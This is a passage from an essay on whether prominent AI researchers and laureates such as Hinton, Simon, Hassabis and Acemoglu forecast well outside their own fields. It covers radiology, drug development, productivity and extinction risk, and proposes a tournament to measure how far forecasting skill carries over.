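His claim about cancer is further outside his field. Αρσενίου quotes him as saying that people who have a full-body MRI scan every year, interpreted by AI, basically no longer need to die of cancer. AI might well find more small tumours. But specialists in screening are the people to judge whether finding them saves lives, because some small tumours would never have caused harm, some dangerous ones spread early, and cancers of the blood often form no lump at all. The Spanish radiologist interviewed by Xataka said that AI already creates more work than it saves and can lead to unnecessary tests, for instance by mistaking a nipple for a tumour on a chest X-ray.

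Townhall uses Hinton's error to argue against heavy regulation of AI, on the grounds that politicians know even less than he does. But it also predicts that AI will mainly raise productivity, though its writer may not know the industries involved either. The radiology case is a reason to distrust confident predictions about unfamiliar jobs, including reassuring ones.

### Three other laureates

Forecasting outside his field probably doesn't fully explain Hinton's error, because Herbert Simon knew both machines and organisations about as well as anyone has, and he also forecast badly. Simon helped to found AI research and won the Turing Award in 1975. Three years later he won the Nobel Prize in economics for his work on how organisations make decisions. In 1965 he forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a person could do. By 1985 they still could not do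 most people's jobs, or even reliably recognise everyday objects.

Simon made the forecast in 1965, before he won either prize, so nobody could have believed it then because of the prizes. His case still shows that competence in every relevant field may not be enough to forecast well. Ballantyne's definition of an expert allows for this, because it includes people who handle the available evidence well even when that evidence is incomplete or misleading. Early programs had proved theorems and played draughts, but few people knew how much harder it would be to make a machine see.

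Hassabis has spoken of AI helping to cure all disease in about a decade. He has a stronger claim to be heard on this than Hinton had on radiology, because AlphaFold solved a real problem in biology. But knowing a protein's shape is an early step towards a drug. Researchers must also find out whether changing what the protein does will help patients, and then test the drug in people. Those tests take years, and most drugs fail them. Finding out whether a treatment prevents dementia over five years would still take at least five years, however quickly the drug was designed. Hassabis also runs a company that develops drugs, so he can ask people who know these obstacles, though he has a financial reason to be optimistic. His forecast has the same weakness as Hinton's if he is mistaking the part of medicine that AI does well for the whole of it.

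Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, has studied automation and wages for years but doesn't build AI. He estimated AI's effect on productivity over ten years by multiplying the share of the economy it would affect by the average cost saving, and concluded that the gain would be modest. With invented numbers, the gain is 0.75% if AI affects 5% of the economy and cuts costs there by 15%, but 6% if it affects 20% and cuts costs by 30%.

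An economist is well qualified to choose this method, but its result depends mostly on numbers that describe what AI can do. Estimates based on the language models of a few years ago may already be too low, and the method doesn't count wholly new products or faster scientific research. But a computer scientist who supplied higher numbers might forget how slowly companies change, as Hinton did with hospitals. Acemoglu's method at least lets readers see which number they would have to dispute, which they can't do when Hinton calls his forecast "completely obvious".

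### Whether extinction has a home field

Critics can call Hinton a trespasser in radiology because he could have asked radiologists. It is less clear whom he should have asked about human extinction. Nobody has past cases to learn from, so the question may have no experts in Ballantyne's sense. If so, Hinton is not trespassing when he discusses it, but he is not an expert on it either. The same is true of LeCun, Huang and the superforecasters.

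Some parts of the question do fall within existing fields. Machine learning researchers know most about whether present methods could produce systems that surpass people. Computer security specialists know how hard it is to contain a hostile program, biologists can judge whether an engineered disease could kill everyone, and political scientists study how governments respond to a threat. Ballantyne notes that experts can stay within their own field by making conditional claims. For example, Hinton could say that if companies keep building larger systems and nobody stops them, the systems will probably become more intelligent than people. His career gives him some authority on that claim, but much less on whether anyone will stop the companies.

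Expertise on one part may do little to narrow the final answer. Take a single route to extinction with three steps, and suppose that a machine learning researcher somehow knows that the first has a probability of 80% and that the second has a probability of 50% if the first happens. Suppose that the third step, in which people fail to respond in time and nobody survives, could have a probability of anything from 1% to 50%. The overall probability is then:

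lowest: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.4%

highest: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20%

The researcher knows two of the three steps perfectly, yet the highest answer is still 50 times the lowest. This is one way people who agree about the technology can disagree so widely about extinction. A non-expert can reasonably take Hinton's view of what AI will be able to do more seriously than his 10% to 20% estimate of the chance of extinction, which also depends on his guesses about everything else.

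Ballantyne suspects that we must trespass into other fields to answer most important questions, and he suggests doing it with colleagues from those fields. An expert who has tested an answer on such colleagues deserves more trust than one who has not. By this standard, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and which has more than 100 contributors, deserves more trust on the effects of AI than an interview with him. Such a group could still share a mistake, as the doctors and computer scientists of 2016 did about radiologists.

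### A record that would show how far the skill carries over

One famous error can't show how well AI researchers usually predict the effects of AI. Journalists remember the radiology forecast because it was vivid and wrong, and nobody has collected the less memorable forecasts about jobs that other researchers got right. The 2022 forecasting tournament doesn't help much either, because the AI questions on which the experts beat the superforecasters were in the experts' own field.

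A proper test would give the same questions to AI researchers, economists, superforecasters and people who work in the occupations concerned. For each occupation, it would ask what AI will be able to do by a certain date, how many people will have the job, and what they will earn. The AI researchers' skill would have carried over if they were the most accurate about employment and pay as well as AI's abilities, but not if they were ahead only on abilities. The organisers could also ask some researchers to answer together with a member of the occupation, to find out whether this improves people's judgement outside their own field, as Ballantyne hopes.

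The test would need many questions. If the difference between two groups' Brier scores has a true average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, the organisers would need about 400 independent questions for that average to be twice its standard error (0.2 ÷ √400 = 0.01). Questions about similar jobs are not independent, because one surprise in AI progress could affect radiologists, pathologists and dermatologists together, so the real number would be higher. Statistical offices publish employment and pay for hundreds of occupations, so the organisers could gather enough questions over five or ten years.

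A good result would justify giving more weight to AI researchers' forecasts about the economy. It would be weaker evidence for trusting their forecasts about extinction, which depends on events unlike any in the test. Hinton could contribute to such a record now by giving a date and a probability for his forecast about call centres.
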